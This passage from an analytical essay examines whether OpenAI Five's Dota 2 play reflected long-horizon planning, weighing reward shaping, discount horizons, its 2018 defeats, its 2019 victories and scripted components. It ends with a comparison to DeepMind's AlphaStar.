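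OpenAI also trained an agent for one-against-one games whose reward depended only on whether it won or lost. It learned about ten times more slowly than the agent with shaped rewards, but reached the level of semi-professional players. This agent and a later full-team agent that also learned only from wins and losses show that long-range credit alone could produce competent play. The strategies that impressed viewers came from agents with shaped rewards, and there is no evidence that those strategies would have emerged without shaped rewards.

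### Signs of short-sighted play

Berner and colleagues summarise how OpenAI Five's human opponents described its style. They warn that style is hard to analyse rigorously and that the shaped rewards probably influenced it.

Early in training, OpenAI Five preferred large group fights to gathering resources for later. It often won within 20 minutes if it gained an early advantage, but if the other team avoided the fights, OpenAI Five fell too far behind to recover and lost, often after more than 45 minutes. Later versions put more of the team's resources into the strongest heroes, as human teams do. When these versions were behind, they avoided fights and gathered resources.

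The horizon rose over the same months, so we would expect this development if a short horizon had held the agent back. But an agent early in training might also fight too much with a long horizon, because its value function hasn't yet learned what gold is good for. OpenAI also enlarged the network and added observations in that period, so the change in style doesn't show how much the horizon mattered.

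At one stage, all five heroes stayed together in a single lane and fought anyone who came. Berner and colleagues describe this as a local minimum, a habit that is hard to leave because every small change makes things worse. Staying together brought more reward in the short term, but the team missed the gold from the other two lanes. OpenAI responded with "lane assignments". In each training game, it randomly assigned each hero to some of the lanes and subtracted 0.15 points for each second the hero spent elsewhere. A hero lost 9 points for a minute in the wrong lane, more than the reward for winning. In the 2018 version, the penalty stopped at a random time during the game.

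The lane assignments forced the agent to try arrangements of heroes that it would not have chosen, and may have helped it discover the lane trade. But they may not have been necessary, since agents trained without them did almost as well in a small test.

The final agent moved its heroes around the map more often than people do, and it more readily used abilities with long recharge times, which people tend to save in case a better opportunity comes. The discount factor explains little of this apparent impatience. With a horizon of 840 seconds and rewards scaled by game time, a shaped reward two minutes away keeps 78% of its weight, so waiting is worthwhile if the later opportunity is at least 28% better. With a horizon of 60 seconds, the later opportunity would have to be eight times as good. People may also save these abilities for too long, since an ability that is ready provides no benefit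 while it goes unused.

A discounted reward gives the agent a reason to win quickly. With a horizon of 840 seconds, a win 20 minutes from now has about four times the weight of one 40 minutes from now. This fits OpenAI's account of the 2018 agent, which moved on from the opening phase faster than its opponents and gave early gold and experience to its support heroes, who usually have to leave them to teammates. The team then reached its full strength sooner and could press its advantage. Preferring early results is reasonable in a game where a long match gives the opponent more chances to recover.

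### The defeats of August 2018

OpenAI Five lost both of its games at The International, the yearly world championship, in August 2018. Pain Gaming beat it after 52 minutes, and a team listed as Chinese Legends beat it after almost 46 minutes.

Both games fit a pattern in the match record that Berner and colleagues publish. From June to August 2018, OpenAI Five won seven games, averaging 22 minutes, and lost five, averaging 44 minutes. Every win was shorter than every loss. The obvious reading is that the agent could overwhelm people early but couldn't plan for the later stages of a game.

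Game length is weaker evidence than it seems. A team that attacks early tends to win early when the attack works, whether or not it could also have won later. In five of the seven wins, the people surrendered, which shortened those games further. The people who survive the early attacks are also usually the stronger players.

The agent also had unusual handicaps at The International. Until early August, it played with several couriers, the units that carry items from the shop to the heroes. On 17 August, OpenAI moved to a new version of the game. The next day, four days before the event, it switched to a single courier and removed some observations that it considered cheating. In the last few days, the engineers kept changing the learning rate in the hope of a surprising improvement, which they later listed among their "bloopers". The LSTM was also half its final width until OpenAI doubled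 it three days after the second defeat.

On 5 October, OpenAI Five beat the professional Team Lithium three times, and two of those games lasted more than 48 minutes. If the agent had been unable to play long games in August, it had largely overcome this within six weeks. Team Lithium may have been a weaker opponent. Berner and colleagues don't date the increases in the discount horizon, so we can't tell whether one of them came between the two events. The larger LSTM could also explain the improvement.

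### What the victory of 2019 changed

In April 2019, OpenAI Five beat OG in games of 38 and 21 minutes. OpenAI had written in 2018 that researchers, including its own, generally expected long time horizons to require fundamentally new methods. One such method was hierarchical reinforcement learning, in which one part of the system sets goals for another to pursue over a longer period. OpenAI concluded that "we haven't been giving today's algorithms enough credit", at least when they run at sufficient scale and with a reasonable way of exploring. It noted that the longest half-life in the paper that introduced PPO was half a second, one six-hundredth of OpenAI Five's at the time.

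The victory partly answered that question. It showed that an ordinary LSTM agent, trained with PPO and without a hierarchy, could beat the best human team despite the length of the games. The match was played under OpenAI's restrictions, which allowed 17 of the game's 117 heroes and excluded a few items.

A sceptic can accept this and still doubt that the agent planned as far ahead as people do. Perhaps it won through execution, and its strategy was only good enough to avoid being outclassed. It saw everything visible to its team at once, its five heroes shared nearly all their information, and it seemed to judge very precisely when a hero with little health could safely attack. With these advantages in every fight, it could win without a better plan for the next 20 minutes. It may also have learned what to do in thousands of separate situations, through more practice than any person could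 get, instead of working out plans during a game.

The evidence doesn't favour the view that the agent won by fast reactions. Its average reaction time rose from 80 milliseconds in June 2018 to 217 in the final system, not much less than the 250 or so that people need in simple tests. It became far stronger while losing most of its advantage in speed. Blitz also estimated in 2018 that the agent was only about average at landing the final blow on creeps, which is how players earn gold from them. Its choice of objectives already resembled a professional team's, so its strategy was better than its skill at landing those blows.

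Several of the longest-term decisions, however, didn't come from the LSTM. Scripts controlled item purchases and the order in which heroes improved their abilities. OpenAI credits Adam Michalik in its acknowledgements with the strategy for saving gold for buybacks, payments that return a dead hero to the game immediately.

A separate program chose the heroes before the match. It took the agent's estimated chance of winning with each of the 4.9 million possible pairs of teams, then searched for the choice that would give the agent the best chance of winning against the strongest replies. In the first game against OG, the estimate rose from 53% to 65% after OG's first choice, and OG's next two choices raised it further, so OpenAI Five was the clear favourite by its own estimate before play began. The estimate is a learned forecast over a whole game, but the program looked ahead by explicit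 search, as a chess program does.

A few days after the match against OG, OpenAI let the public play against the agent for four days. If the agent had been badly short-sighted, some teams should have found a slow strategy that beat it reliably. It won 99.4% of the 7,257 games. Opponents abandoned nearly half of the games it won, but it also won 99% of the games that weren't abandoned. Twenty-nine teams beat it, 42 times in all. Four days is a short time to find a weakness, and most of the players were not professionals. Still, these games are better evidence than the two against OG that the agent's strategy had no easily exploited weakness.

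OpenAI's reading and the sceptical one are largely compatible. The better results with higher discount factors suggest that training did optimise over a long horizon, but the finished agent may still have won most of its games by fighting better. To separate the effect of planning from that of fighting skill, OpenAI would have needed opponents that matched the agent's execution and differed only in how far ahead they looked.

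### AlphaStar

The forum comment also mentions AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, which reached professional level in 2019. Like OpenAI Five, it used an LSTM to deal with hidden information and had to act in real time over long games. Berner and colleagues, who worked at the same time as the AlphaStar team, compare the two systems.

AlphaStar had more human help with long-term strategy. StarCraft players have to decide which buildings and units to produce and in what order, and mistakes may matter only much later. OpenAI scripted comparable decisions in Dota 2. DeepMind let the network make the StarCraft decisions, but gave it statistics from recorded human games during training. When AlphaStar prepared an attack minutes in advance, it may have been following a pattern people had worked out, so this isn't good evidence that an LSTM can discover such strategies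 from distant rewards.

DeepMind also made it easier to learn from late results. During training, AlphaStar's value function received the complete state of the game, including what the opponent had hidden from the policy. If the agent secretly builds an army that the opponent has no defence against, the value estimate can rise immediately, which rewards the preparation long before the attack. With only the agent's own view, the estimate has to average over everything the opponent might be doing. OpenAI Five's value function received only the team's own view, and Berner and colleagues suggest trying DeepMind's method in Dota 2.
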